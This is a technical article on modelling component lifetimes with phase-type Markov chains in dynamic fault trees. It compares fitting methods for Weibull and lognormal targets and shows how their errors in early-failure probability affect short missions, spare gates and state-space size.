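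For a highly reliable system, behaviour near time zero usually matters more. Let m be the smallest number of phases through which a component can reach failure. To fail within a short time t, the component must make at least m jumps, each with a probability roughly proportional to t. Near zero, F(t) is therefore close to ctᵐ, where c depends on the starting probabilities and the rates along the shortest routes. Commault and Mocanu express the same fact through the derivatives of the density at zero. For the two-stage component, F(t) is approximately λ²t²/2.

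For small t, a Weibull F(t) grows as tᵏ, where the shape k need not be a whole number. With shape 2, a phase-type distribution can match the power, but its coefficient must also match, and the two-stage component's is 2.5 times too large. With shape 1.5, no choice of phases gives the right power. If one jump can cause failure, the model overestimates the failure probability, and once missions are short enough, the overestimate grows by a factor of about 3.2 each time the mission becomes ten times shorter. If failure takes at least two jumps, the model underestimates the probability by a similarly growing factor. With a shape below 1, the Weibull hazard rate is infinite at zero, which no finite set of rates can reproduce. The lognormal F(t) starts flatter than any power of t, so every phase-type approximation overestimates its failure probability for short enough missions.

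### Sums, minima and maxima

Phase-type lifetimes are convenient for fault trees because combining independent ones gives another phase-type lifetime. Let X have order n, with starting vector a and matrix T, and let Y have order m, with starting vector b and matrix S.

The lifetime of a cold spare pair is the sum X + Y, where X is the lifetime of the first component and Y is that of the second. Its chain passes through the n phases of X and then the m phases of Y, so n + m phases are enough. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) gives the combined matrix in blocks, with T and S on the diagonal, zeros below and the product vb above, where v is the column of exit rates of X and b is the row of starting probabilities of Y. The entries of vb are the rates at which the chain moves from each phase of X to each phase of Y when the first component fails.

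For the minimum, the chain must track both components until one fails. Each of its phases is a pair, one phase of X and one of Y, so it needs nm phases. For the maximum, the chain must continue after the first failure, so it needs n more phases for when only X is still running and m more for when only Y is, which makes nm + n + m in total. Two of the two-stage components therefore need at most four phases for their sum, four for their minimum and eight for their maximum. Because the components are identical, merging symmetric states reduces the last two numbers to three and five.

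The total lifetime of a cold pair of two-stage components has an Erlang distribution with four phases, each with a rate of 0.002 per hour. The probability that the pair fails within 100 hours is 0.000057, which is under 6 times the true figure for the 1,000-hour pair. The exponential model gives 457 times the true figure. The two-stage model is closer even though it matches only the mean of the Weibull distribution.

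Assaf and Levikson's *Closure of Phase Type Distributions Under Operations Arising in Reliability Theory* extends these rules to mixtures and to coherent systems, in which the failure of a component can never repair the system. It also shows that the acyclic phase-type distributions are the smallest class that contains the exponentials and is closed under sums, mixtures and coherent systems. Crouzen and Pulungan's *Acyclic Phase-Type Distributions in Fault Trees* applies the result to trees of AND, OR and voting gates. If every basic event has a phase-type distribution, so does the top event, but its chain can become large because the number of phases multiplies with every component that runs alongside the others.

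### Different chains with the same lifetime

Different chains can have the same lifetime distribution, even when that distribution is exponential. Commault and Mocanu give a simple example. A component leaves its first phase at a rate of 0.005 per hour. With probability 0.2 it fails at that point, and otherwise it enters a second phase, from which it fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour. The rate of failing directly from the first phase is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per hour, so the hazard rate is the same constant in both phases and the lifetime is exponential. Replacing 0.005 with any other rate above 0.001, and adjusting the probability to keep the product at 0.001, gives another chain with the same distribution.

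In their example of a repairable system, three identical machines take turns working, and a single repairer starts only when two are down and continues until all three are fixed. If repairs are ten times as fast as failures, the mean time until all three machines are down is about 22 times the mean life of one machine. The natural chain has four phases and a loop, because completed repairs return the system to its initial state. A Coxian chain with four phases and no loop has exactly the same lifetime distribution. But if repairs are less than about 5.7 times as fast as failures, no acyclic chain can match the distribution, however many phases it has.

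In other cases an acyclic chain exists but needs more phases than a chain with loops. Commault and Mocanu cite a distribution that needs three phases with a loop and four without. When they wrote, no general method was known for finding the smallest chain.

Records of failure times cannot show that a component passes through the phases of a fitted model. A slow stage followed by a fast one gives the same distribution of lifetimes as the fast stage followed by the slow one, but the proportion of surviving components in the second stage at a given age differs between the two. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to inspect components still working, for example by measuring crack length.

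## Fitting phase-type distributions to Weibull and lognormal lifetimes

To model a component's lifetime with a phase-type distribution, an analyst has to choose the number of phases and the rates between them. Okamura and Dohi (2016), in *PH Fitting Algorithm and Its Application to Reliability Engineering*, distinguish two forms of this problem. In approximation, the analyst has a lifetime distribution, such as a Weibull with shape 2, and looks for a chain that reproduces it. In estimation, the analyst has only failure data. Approximation is easier to check because the fit can be compared with the exact distribution.

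A phase-type distribution of order n has a squared coefficient of variation of at least 1/n, which gives a minimum order for each target distribution. The squared coefficient of variation is Γ(1 + 2/k)/Γ(1 + 1/k)² − 1 for a Weibull distribution with shape k and exp(σ²) − 1 for a lognormal, neither of which depends on the mean life.

| Target | Squared coefficient of variation | Minimum phases |
|---|---|---|
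| Weibull, shape 1.5 | 0.461 | 3 |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.273 | 4 |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 0.132 | 8 |
| Weibull, shape 5 | 0.052 | 20 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 0.284 | 4 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.2 | 0.041 | 25 |

These orders are enough to match the mean and variance, but not necessarily the rest of the distribution. In *Fitting Phase-Type Distributions via the EM Algorithm* (1996), Asmussen, Nerman and Olsson fitted phase-type distributions to two lognormals with a mean of 1. With σ = 0.8, the bound is only two phases, but they needed four for a reasonable fit. With σ = 1.8, which makes the lifetime far more variable, two phases were enough. Okamura and Dohi describe the choice of order as an unresolved problem.

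### Matching the mean and variance

The simplest method in common use, due to Henk Tijms, fits a mixture of two Erlang distributions to the lifetime's mean m and squared coefficient of variation c², which must be at most 1. The analyst takes the smallest whole number n that is at least 1/c². The component passes through n − 1 stages with probability p and through n stages otherwise, all at the same rate λ, before it fails.

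This lifetime has a mean of (n − p)/λ and a second moment of (n(n + 1) − 2np)/λ². The ratio of the second moment to the squared mean has to equal 1 + c², which gives a quadratic equation for p. The root that lies between 0 and 1 is

p = [nc² − √(n(1 + c²) − n²c²)] / (1 + c²),

and the rate follows as λ = (n − p)/m. A pocket calculator is enough. The chain needs only n phases, because a component with n − 1 stages can use the same series and skip the first.

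For one component of the 1,000-hour pair, c² is 0.273 and n is 4. The formulas give a mixture of a three-stage Erlang distribution, with probability 0.191, and a four-stage one, with probability 0.809, both with a stage rate of 0.00381 per hour. At 1,000 hours the fitted failure probability is 0.567, close to the true 0.544. At 100 hours it is 0.00185, about a quarter of the true 0.00782, and at 10 hours it is 0.0000018, about 1/44 of the true 0.000079.

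The error comes from the number of stages. Even the shortest route to failure takes three jumps, so the fitted probability grows as t³ for small t, while the Weibull probability grows as t². For the cold spare pair, the two lifetimes together take six, seven or eight stages. The fitted model gives a failure probability of 0.0617 at 1,000 hours, compared with a true value of 0.0757, but at 100 hours it gives 0.00000017, compared with 0.0000102. An analyst who checked the mean, the variance and the 1,000-hour result would find nothing badly wrong, but would understate the risk of a 100-hour mission by a factor of 60. The exponential model had a larger error, a factor of 457, but it overstated the risk.

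Matching the mean and variance can also give the wrong probability of early failure for components with early defects. When the squared coefficient of variation, c², exceeds 1, analysts commonly fit a mixture of two exponentials, each contributing half of the mean. A Weibull component with shape 0.5 and a mean of 1,000 hours has a c² of 5. Its probability of failing within 10 hours is 0.132, but the mixture with the same mean and variance gives 0.017.

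*Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis for Systems with Nonexponential Failure Components* (Yuge and Yanagi, 2013) applies Tijms's procedure to dynamic fault trees. The method requires the probability that components fail in a particular sequence. Yuge and Yanagi derive this probability for Erlang lifetimes and replace any other lifetime with a mixture of two Erlang distributions that has the same mean and standard deviation. They report, from a numerical example, that the method works well for complex systems. This is plausible for the order of failure over a long mission. For example, if A and B have Weibull lifetimes of shape 2 and A's mean is twice B's, A fails first with probability 0.2. Tijms's mixtures give 0.186, while exponentials give 0.333. However, if the mission is short compared with the mean lifetimes, the mixtures' error at early times affects the results for the tree.

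### Adding the third moment

The third moment contains information about skewness, which the mean and variance leave out. Bobbio, Horváth and Telek published a method in 2005 that matches three moments with the fewest phases an acyclic chain allows. LINE Solver's *APHFrom3Moments.m*, an open implementation, shows the steps:

1. Start with two phases, and add one at a time until the three moments fall within the known limits for acyclic chains of that order.
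2. Choose between two layouts, according to the moments. Both have n − 1 stages at one rate and a single stage at another. In one layout, the odd stage comes last and some components start there. In the other, it comes first and some components skip it.
3. Solve for the two rates and the starting probability, either by formula or from the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial.

The calculation takes almost no time. When it fails, it is usually because no chain within the allowed order matches the moments. LINE Solver allows up to 100 phases by default, and if a match would take more, it moves the moments to the nearest attainable values before looking for a chain. A lifetime whose standard deviation is 5% of its mean would require 400 phases, so the default limit is too low to reproduce its variance. R Documentation's *PH fitting with three moments*, the manual page for a similar function in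 the mapfit package, warns that the Bobbio method often returns an error. The function's default method is an algorithm by Osogami and Harchol-Balter, which first checks whether a match exists. According to *Closed form solutions for mapping general distributions to quasi-minimal PH distributions*, that algorithm uses explicit formulas throughout and at most one phase more than the smallest acyclic chain.

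The mapfit manual uses a Weibull distribution with shape 2 as its example, the same shape as in the 1,000-hour pair. Matching its third moment requires at least five phases. Bobbio's formulas give four phases at 0.00477 per hour followed by a fifth at 0.00423 per hour. A component starts in the first phase with probability 0.911 and in the last with probability 0.089. The table compares the resulting failure probabilities with the exact values and with those from Tijms's fit.

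| System | Time (hours) | Exact | Two moments, four phases | Three moments, five phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 10 | 0.0000785 | 0.0000018 | 0.0037 |
| One component | 100 | 0.00782 | 0.00185 | 0.0310 |
| One component | 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| Both running | 100 | 0.0000612 | 0.0000034 | 0.00096 |
| Both running | 1,000 | 0.296 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Cold spare | 100 | 0.0000102 | 0.00000017 | 0.00054 |
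| Cold spare | 1,000 | 0.0757 | 0.0617 | 0.0753 |

Matching the third moment removes nearly all of the error at 1,000 hours. At 100 hours, it turns an underestimate into an overestimate that is almost as large, and the cold pair's fitted failure probability is 53 times too high. The 9% of components that start in the last stage can fail in a single jump, so the fitted probability grows in proportion to t. The error is conservative here, but the method doesn't guarantee an overestimate.

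*An investigation of phase-distribution moment-matching algorithms for use in queueing models* (1991) compares two- and three-moment fits for estimating mean queue length, and finds that each is better in some circumstances. *An Unconstrained Optimization Approach to Moment Fitting with Phase Type Distributions* (2025) tests an older optimisation method on 5, 10 and 20 moments, with up to 50 phases. Matching moments is an indirect way to fit early failures, because the rth moment weights each lifetime by its rth power. In the 1,000-hour component, failures in the first 100 hours contribute about 3 parts in 100,000 of the second moment and 2 parts in a million of the third.

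### Maximum likelihood

Instead of summarising the lifetimes by their moments, one can look for the chain that makes the observed lifetimes most probable. Bobbio and Telek, in *A Benchmark for PH Estimation Algorithms*, attribute the difficulty of this kind of fitting largely to the number of parameters and the non-linear way in which the distribution depends on them. Asmussen and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, or EM, an algorithm for problems where part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the route that each component took through the phases. With the full routes, estimation would be simple: the rate from phase i to phase j would be the number of such jumps divided by the total time spent in i. The algorithm alternates between guessing the routes and applying that rule:

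1. Choose the number of phases, the permitted jumps and some starting values for the probabilities and rates.
2. For each observed lifetime, use the current values to calculate the probability of each starting phase, the expected time in each phase and the expected number of jumps of each kind.
3. Add these up over all lifetimes. Set each starting probability to the expected share of components that started there, and each rate to expected jumps divided by expected time.
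4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

No iteration of the algorithm can lower the likelihood, and the fitted mean equals the sample mean after each one. Jump rates that start at zero stay at zero, so a Coxian starting point leads to a Coxian result. To approximate a known distribution, Asmussen and colleagues replace the sample with a fine grid of times, weighted by the target density g. *Fitting phase-type scale mixtures to heavy-tailed data and distributions* (2017) justifies this step by treating the target as a sample of infinite size. The algorithm then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the integral of g(t) ln(g(t)/f(t)), where f is the fitted density. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

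Computing time rises steeply with the number of phases. On a mid-1990s workstation, with 100 observations, ten repetitions took 8 seconds for a general chain with five phases and 170 seconds for one with ten. A ten-phase Coxian chain took 40 seconds. With the 1,000 to 10,000 repetitions used in the experiments, a ten-phase general fit could take two days. The Coxian form was almost as good in most of those experiments. Computers are much faster now, and Okamura and Dohi give a version that replaces the differential equations in step 2 with uniformisation, a sum over the possible numbers of jumps. Their version also accepts grouped, truncated and missing data.

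EM can also stop at a local optimum. When Asmussen and colleagues fitted ten phases to a uniform distribution, two random starting points gave visibly different densities with almost equal likelihoods. Sudden changes in the hazard rate were also difficult to fit. Eruption durations of a Yellowstone geyser, none shorter than 1.67 minutes in their sample, were hard to fit even with 15 general or 30 Coxian phases.

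Asmussen and colleagues fitted two and six phases to a Weibull distribution with shape 1.5 and judged the results from plots. *Extending Continuous Time Bayesian Networks for Parametric Distributions* (Perreault, Thornton and colleagues, 2015) measures the error for the same target with scale 1. It uses search methods such as a genetic algorithm to minimise a modified divergence, summed over times up to 2.5. For two phases, the divergence came to 0.0361. The fitted rates, which the paper also prints, give a failure probability within 3% of the true one at time 0.1, but 1.7 times too high at 0.01 and 4.7 times too high at 0.001. The variance bound requires at least three phases for this target, so no two-phase chain can match both its mean and its variance.

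Maximising likelihood does little to prevent this error, because likelihood weights each period by the probability of failing in it. Suppose a fit to the 1,000-hour component has a density four times too low over the first 100 hours. Fewer than 1% of components fail in that time, so this adds only about 0.005 to the divergence, after accounting for the probability moved elsewhere. An optimiser could return such a fit if it matched slightly better around the mean.

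### Hyper-Erlang fitting

Much of the computation in EM goes into calculating the time spent in each phase. In *A Novel Approach for Fitting Probability Distributions to Real Trace Data*, Thümmler, Buchholz and Telek (2005) avoid this calculation by using a hyper-Erlang distribution, a mixture of Erlang branches with different lengths and rates. They criticize many earlier methods for poor efficiency and numerical stability. With a hyper-Erlang distribution, the only missing information is which branch each component took. The input is a set of lifetimes and a total number of phases. For a given division of the phases into branches, the algorithm calculates the probability that each lifetime came from each branch. It then sets each branch's rate to its number of phases divided by the average lifetime, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. The output is a probability and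 a rate for every branch.

A program can choose the division by trying every option and keeping the one with the highest likelihood, but the number of divisions grows quickly, from 42 for ten phases to 627 for twenty and more than 200,000 for fifty. *Automated phase-type distribution fitting via expectation maximization* instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones, and scores each fit with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Engineers don't need to program the fitting themselves, because LINE Solver includes the hyper-Erlang algorithm, and HyperStar, a tool from Freie Universität Berlin, lets users fit such mixtures through a graphical interface.

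The typical weakness is the large number of phases, since separate branches do not share stages. Asmussen and colleagues raised the same objection to Erlang mixtures, and it matters more in a dynamic tree, where the phase counts of components that run at the same time are multiplied together. The shortest branch also determines the earliest failures. If the algorithm selects a branch with one stage, the model overstates the risk of very short missions for any component with a rising hazard rate. If the shortest branch has three stages, the model understates that risk for a component with Weibull shape 2, as Tijms's method did.

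### Why lognormal lifetimes are hard at both ends

A finite chain can match neither the very flat start of a lognormal's failure probability nor its falling hazard rate late in life. A series of many stages keeps early failures rare, but it also makes long lives rare. The chain also needs a slow phase that some components enter to produce long lives, and adding this phase must not create a short path to failure.

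For a lognormal lifetime with σ = 0.5 and a mean of 1,000 hours, Tijms's method again gives three or four stages, with almost the same parameters as for the Weibull component. The fitted probability of failure within 100 hours is 0.0023, about 340 times the true value of 0.0000066. At 5,000 hours, the fitted survival probability is too low by a factor of 32. The early error is in the opposite direction from the Weibull case, although the method and the number of phases are the same.

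The lognormal and Weibull components have the same mean and nearly the same variance, but their probabilities of failing within 100 hours differ by a factor of about 1,200. A method that uses only the mean and variance must therefore produce almost the same estimate for both, which here is wrong in each case.

The 2017 paper on scale mixtures models slowly decaying tails by mixing infinitely many copies of a chain, each running at a different speed. This takes few parameters, but the Markov chain of a fault tree can include only finitely many of the copies. For a short mission, the tail hardly matters, and an analyst can use the phases to fit the early part of the lifetime distribution.

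### Fitting for the mission

One remedy is to measure the fitting error only over the period of interest. Perreault and colleagues set the upper limit of their sum by hand, and an analyst could set it to the mission time. The first 100 hours would then carry all of the weight instead of less than 1%. Another is to adapt a method like that of Bause (2020), which uses least squares to fit mixtures of Erlangs to the density, the distribution function and the moments together. Giving early values of the distribution function more weight can improve the fit at early times while still taking the rest of the distribution into account.

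The chain can also be fitted to match the failure probability at a chosen early time. Two equal stages suit the 1,000-hour component because failure takes two jumps, so the early failure probability grows as t², like the Weibull's. A stage rate of 0.00131 per hour gives the correct value of 0.00782 at 100 hours. The cold pair then fails within 100 hours with probability 0.0000109, only 7% above the true figure, and one component's failure probability at 10 hours is 8% too high. An exponential calibrated at the same point was three times too high for the cold pair. The two-stage model is less accurate at later times. At 1,000 hours, it gives 0.375 for one component instead of 0.544, and 0.044 for the cold pair instead of 0.076. Its mean life is about 1,530 hours.

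A higher order can improve the fit at both ends, but slowly if the analyst only refines the time scale. Suppose the analyst divides the component's life into intervals of length d and replaces a lifetime that ends in the jth interval with j stages of mean length d. The number N of stages that could have been completed by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean t/d, so the fitted failure probability is the average of F(dN), where F is the Weibull distribution function. When F(t) is close to t²/η², this average is close to (t² + td)/η², which is too high by a fraction d/t. Intervals of 100 hours therefore double the failure probability at 100 hours. Reducing that error to 10% requires 10-hour intervals, and thus 300 phases to cover the first 3,000 hours. For a short mission, the length of the shortest route to failure and its rates matter more than the total number of phases.

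Transforming the time scale avoids the need for approximation when modelling a single component. If T has a Weibull distribution with shape k, then Tᵏ is exponential, so a single phase is exact on the transformed scale. *Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data* (2020) derives an EM algorithm for Markov chains with such transformations. With this approach, however, each spare needs its own transformation.

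### When there are few failures

All of these errors are calculated on the assumption that the target distribution is correct. But engineers often estimate the Weibull shape from only a few failures, and a chain that matches the fitted Weibull exactly also reproduces any error in its shape. For n complete lifetimes, the standard error of an estimated shape k is about 0.78k/√n in large samples. For an estimate of 2, an approximate 95% range is 1.2 to 3.2 with ten failures and 1.7 to 2.3 with a hundred. The next table gives the resulting probability that one component fails within 100 hours, with the mean held at 1,000 hours.

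| Failures observed | Range of shape | Failure probability at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.0004 to 0.053 |
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0.0035 to 0.016 |

Tijms's figure of 0.00185 lies well inside the range for ten failures, where uncertainty about the shape is much larger than the error of the fit. It lies below the range for a hundred failures, where the fit is the larger source of error. The range for ten failures is rough and leaves out uncertainty about the mean.

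Adding phases cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the data. Okamura and Dohi note that moment matching works well for a known distribution, but that moments estimated from a sample contain errors. For estimation from data, they recommend choosing the order with an information criterion, which weighs the improvement in fit against the number of parameters. Such a criterion still measures fit over the whole sample. In a sample of ten components of the 1,000-hour type, the expected number of failures in the first 100 hours is 0.08, so there will usually be none.

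The early part of the curve then depends on the distribution family the engineer chose. Ten failures will rarely distinguish a Weibull with shape 2 from a lognormal with σ = 0.5, yet their failure probabilities at 100 hours differ by a factor of about 1,200. Fitting the chain more closely to the chosen distribution does not help with this choice. Physical knowledge of the failure mechanism can help, as can a test of many components over the length of the mission, even if most of them survive. Without such evidence, an analyst can fit a separate chain to each plausible family and shape and solve the tree with each, so that the spread of the results includes the uncertainty about early failures.

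## Putting phase-type lifetimes into the gates of a tree

A fitted chain describes one component, so to use it in a dynamic tree, an analyst has to join it to the chains of the other components. In the ordinary translation, a component is either working or failed, and it fails in a single jump at rate λ. A component with n phases has n working conditions instead of one, so the system's state has to include the current phase of every working component as well as the failures.

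A component moves from phase i to phase j at the rate in row i and column j of its matrix T. This jump does not change the output of any gate, because the component still works. The component fails from phase i at the exit rate of that phase, and the analyst applies the gates only then. For a cold pair of two-stage components, the chain has five states: primary new, primary worn, spare new, spare worn and system failed.

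If a spare can start in any of several phases, the jump that switches it on has to split among them. Arnold and colleagues avoid this in their program DFTCalc by requiring a single starting phase. Fitted distributions often violate this requirement. In the three-moment fit to the 1,000-hour component, for example, 8.9% of components start in the last phase. Rewriting the chain in Coxian form makes every component start in the first phase, with a 7.9% chance in this example of failing directly from it.

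### State counts for each gate

An OR gate fails at the minimum of its inputs' lifetimes, an AND gate at their maximum and a cold spare gate at their sum. The table gives the number of states, including absorbing ones, for two different components that have n phases each and feed no other gate.

| Gate | States | n = 1 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | n² + 1 | 2 | 17 |
| AND | (n + 1)² | 4 | 25 |
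| Priority-AND | n² + n + 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Cold spare | 2n + 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Warm spare | (n + 1)² | 4 | 25 |

The cold spare needs few states because only one component ages at a time. The priority-AND gate has two absorbing states. If the left input fails first, the chain then tracks the phases of the right one until the gate fails. If the right input fails first, the gate can never fail, and the chain can stop. With repair, the gate needs a longer record, because a failed input may return and fail again. *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) uses five states for a priority-AND gate with two inputs: neither has failed, only the left has failed, only the right has failed, both have failed with the right one first, and both have failed but not with the right one first.

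The phases also change the probability that the components fail in a given order. Suppose A and B each have two equal stages and A's mean life is twice B's. While both are working, the next stage to end belongs to A with probability 1/3. A fails first if it completes two stages before B does, which can happen in the orders AA, ABA or BAA. The total probability is 1/9 + 2/27 + 2/27, or 0.259. With the same ratio of means, exponential lifetimes give 0.333 and Weibull lifetimes of shape 2 give 0.2, so the two-stage model is closer to the Weibull result than the exponential model is.

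A functional dependency gate adds no phases. When its trigger fails, every dependent component jumps to its failed state from whatever phase it has reached.

### Warm spares keep their phase

Arnold and colleagues model a warm spare with two copies of the same chain, one for standby and one for use. They multiply every rate in the standby copy by the dormancy factor α. When the spare is switched on, it moves to the same phase in the other copy, so it keeps any wear from standby.

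Multiplying all the rates by α has the same effect as running the component's clock at speed α. If a spare waits for u hours and then runs for s hours, the matrix exponentials for the two periods combine as

exp(αTu)exp(Ts) = exp(T(αu + s)).

The spare therefore survives both periods with probability R(αu + s), as if it had been in use for αu + s hours from new. Every chain with the same lifetime distribution gives this probability, whichever phases the analyst fitted.

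The rule also gives a formula for a single warm pair with any lifetime distribution. If the primary fails at time u, then by time t the spare has waited for u hours and could have run for t − u. Its age would be αu + t − u, or t − (1 − α)u. The pair has failed by time t with probability

∫₀ᵗ f(u)F(t − (1 − α)u)du.

With α = 1, this is F(t)², the result for two components running together, and with α = 0, it is the distribution of the sum of their lifetimes. For the 1,000-hour pair with α = 0.5, it gives a failure probability of 0.0000281 at 100 hours, between 0.0000102 for a cold spare and 0.0000612 for a hot one. The two-stage chain calibrated to the failure probability at 100 hours gives 0.0000291, which is only 3% too high. With more components, or with a spare that several gates share, the integral has more dimensions and the chain is easier to use.

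The physical assumption is that a component ages in standby as it does in use, but more slowly. This is plausible for a pump that turns over slowly while it waits, but false if idle components fail from external causes that leave no wear on the survivors. Suppose a two-stage component with a mean life of 1,000 hours and α = 0.2 spends 1,000 hours in standby. In the model it ages by 200 hours, and it fails in standby with probability 0.062. If it survives, it fails in its first 100 hours of use with probability 0.064. But if flooding caused all the standby failures, the survivors would be as good as new, and the probability of failure in the first 100 hours of use would be 0.018.

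Early defects can make the assumption dangerous. In the earlier example, 10% of components are defective and fail at 0.01 per hour. With α = 0.1, 63% of the defective spares fail in the model during 1,000 hours in standby. But if the defect causes failures only under power, none of them will have failed before they are needed. A single factor α also cannot represent the damage that storage can cause, such as dried-out seals or a discharged battery, or the shock of switching on.

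One alternative is to describe standby separately. Budde and colleagues give each spare a dormancy distribution, which need not be a slowed version of its failure distribution, and apply the failure distribution only once the spare is active. The analyst must then decide how much standby time counts towards wear. If the failure distribution starts from age zero at activation, standby time does not count.

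### What repair restores

Repair adds a jump from the failed state to the first phase if the component comes back as good as new, or to a later phase if the repair is partial. The repair time can have phases too, which helps when it is lognormal. In the two-processor system of Frattini and colleagues, returning a repaired processor at its old age instead of as new more than halved the system's mean life, so the choice of phase after repair can matter as much as the fit of the phase-type distribution.

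Returning a component to service at its old age is difficult. In the two-stage model, a component can fail only from the worn phase, and returning it to that phase gives it a hazard rate of 0.002 per hour. Among components that have survived to 100 hours, only one in six is worn, so their average hazard rate is 0.00033 per hour. A component that fails at 100 hours and returns to the worn phase is therefore six times as likely to fail in the next hour as an average survivor of the same age. Giving it the survivors' hazard rate would require its age, which cannot be determined from the phase.

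Partial repair also makes the choice of chain matter. Suppose a component's life consists of one stage with a mean of 800 hours and another with a mean of 200. Both orders give the same lifetime distribution. But if each repair returns the component to the start of its last stage, it then runs for an average of 200 hours if the shorter stage comes last and 800 if the longer one does. Data on first failures cannot be used to distinguish the two orders, so an engineer would need records of failures after repair.

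Repair policies enlarge the state further. Budde and colleagues attach components to a repair box, which selects the failed component to repair next. Under a first-come, first-served policy, the chain would have to record the queue.

### How quickly the chain grows

Ten components with exponential lifetimes need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If each lifetime has four phases, a component has five conditions instead of two, and the chain has up to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states, not counting any added to record the order of failures. Each state has eight outgoing transitions on average, so the generator matrix has about 78 million rates outside its diagonal, which a modern computer can store. Twenty such components would need about 95 trillion states, too many for any computer to list one by one, compared with about a million if their lifetimes were exponential.

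Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of states. If the ten components are identical and play the same part in the tree, only the number of components in each condition matters, and 1,001 states are enough. Independence also helps. If the tree splits into two subtrees of five components that share nothing, two chains of 3,125 states replace the single chain of 9.8 million. A spare shared between the two halves would rule out this split. Experiments in *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees* confirm that analysing independent subtrees one at a time can limit the number of states.

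### Building the distribution gate by gate

Crouzen and Pulungan show that a coherent tree with phase-type inputs has a phase-type top event. This suggests that an analyst can work upwards from the leaves instead of building one chain for the whole tree. At each gate, the program combines the input distributions into one chain and looks for a smaller chain with the same lifetime distribution. The next gate receives only the smaller chain.

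Pulungan and Hermanns describe an algorithm for the reduction:

1. Rewrite the acyclic chain as a series of phases in order of increasing rate, in which a component may start at any phase.
2. Test whether a phase is redundant. The test uses the Laplace transform of the distribution, which is a ratio of two polynomials, and checks whether the factor belonging to that phase cancels.
3. If it does, solve a set of linear equations for new starting probabilities without that phase. Remove the phase if none of these is negative.
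4. Repeat until no phase can go.

The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of phases. If the rates are chosen at random, the result is the smallest possible chain with probability one. Pulungan (2009), in *Reduction of Acyclic Phase-Type Representations*, shows that the algorithm reduces a chain at least as far as lumping, the usual method of merging states that behave alike. It can go much further. For example, an AND gate with two identical components, each with ten equal stages, has 120 phases before reduction. Merging mirror-image states leaves 65, and the smallest chain has 29.

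As a case study, Pulungan and Hermanns use a computer with three processors, two memories and a bus. It fails if all the processors fail, both memories fail or the bus fails. Each component has an Erlang lifetime with the same number of phases. The mean lives are 5 years for a processor, 3.33 for a memory and 7.14 for the bus, whatever the number of phases. In APHzip's *Case Studies*, which cover the same system, the tree becomes a single formula:

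min(min(max(max(P1, P2), P3), max(M1, M2)), B).

The table gives the number of phases in the full chain, in the largest intermediate chain the program handled, and in the final chain. The times are sums of the published figures.

| Phases per component | Full chain | Largest intermediate | Final | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 6 | under 3 seconds |
| 5 | 37,625 | 450 | 114 | under 3 seconds |
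| 10 | 1,596,000 | 1,950 | 249 | about 22 seconds |
| 20 | 81,488,000 | 8,100 | 519 | 5 minutes |
| 50 | over 17 billion | 51,750 | 1,329 | 3.3 hours |
| 100 | over 1 trillion | 208,500 | 2,679 | 64 hours |

The full chain has ((n + 1)³ − 1)((n + 1)² − 1)n phases, a number that grows as n⁶, while the final chain has only 27n − 21. The system's reliability is (1 − F_P³)(1 − F_M²)R_B, where the subscripts stand for a processor, a memory and the bus. Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms of the form tʲ exp(−bt). Six values of b occur, one for each combination of one, two or three processors with one or two memories, and for each the highest power of t is a multiple of n − 1. This makes 27n − 21 terms in total, and the smallest chain has one phase for each.

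The tree in the case study is static, so finding its failure probability doesn't require a chain. Substituting the component distributions into the same formula gives a probability of failure within one year of 0.194 with exponential lifetimes and 0.0011 with five phases. The reduced chain is useful when the computer is part of a dynamic model, for instance as a spare for another computer, because the chain can then serve as a single basic event with a few hundred phases.

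The minimum and maximum rules require independent inputs, so the method does not work with shared events. If the same power supply feeds two gates, conditioning on whether it has failed by time t still gives the correct failure probability in a static tree, but does not directly give a chain to pass to the next gate.

Dynamic gates are difficult for a related reason. The reduced chain preserves the timing of a subtree's failure but not which of its components have failed. If a gate elsewhere in the tree depends on one of those components (for example, because two gates share a spare), the reduced chain no longer represents that component separately. A subtree can be a warm spare only if all its components have the same dormancy factor, because a single factor must scale every rate in the chain. A priority-AND gate may never fail, so its failure time is not an ordinary lifetime.

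If a dynamic subtree has no repair, shares nothing with the rest of the tree and is certain to fail eventually, its failure time is still phase-type. One can build its Markov chain in the usual way, reduce the chain and use it as a basic event in the larger tree.

DFTCalc also works step by step but keeps the information that other gates need. It turns every basic event and gate into a small chain that can send and receive signals, such as "failed" or "switch on". It then combines two of these chains, hides any signal that no remaining chain uses, merges states with equivalent behaviour, and repeats this until one chain is left. This method handles shared spares and dynamic gates, but its reduction is weaker than Pulungan's.

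The method works well when the tree is regular. For a parallel computer with four groups of four processors, similar to the one that Dugan and colleagues studied, Arnold and colleagues obtained a final chain of 72 states in about four minutes. With five processors per group, the chain had 400 states and took ten minutes to obtain. The components in these examples had exponential lifetimes, and every added phase would increase the number of states.

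### What current programs accept

DFTCalc accepts exponential and acyclic phase-type lifetimes. It reads trees in the text format of Galileo, an earlier program for dynamic fault trees, and lets any subtree act as a spare or a trigger, whereas some earlier programs allowed only basic events in those roles. The 2013 version did not include repair. The program of Basgöze and colleagues, built on the model checker Storm, still requires exponential lifetimes in the dynamic parts of a tree.

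A program that accepts only exponential lifetimes can represent stages in series. A two-stage component has the same lifetime as a primary with a cold spare, so a spare gate with two exponential basic events can represent it. This works for components that run from the start and for cold spares, provided the program allows one spare gate inside another.

APHzip, a set of tools from Saarland University, performs the gate-by-gate calculation. It generates acyclic phase-type distributions, computes their sums, minimums and maximums, and applies the reduction. It has no gates for failure order or shared spares, so an analyst working on a dynamic tree must export the result to another program.

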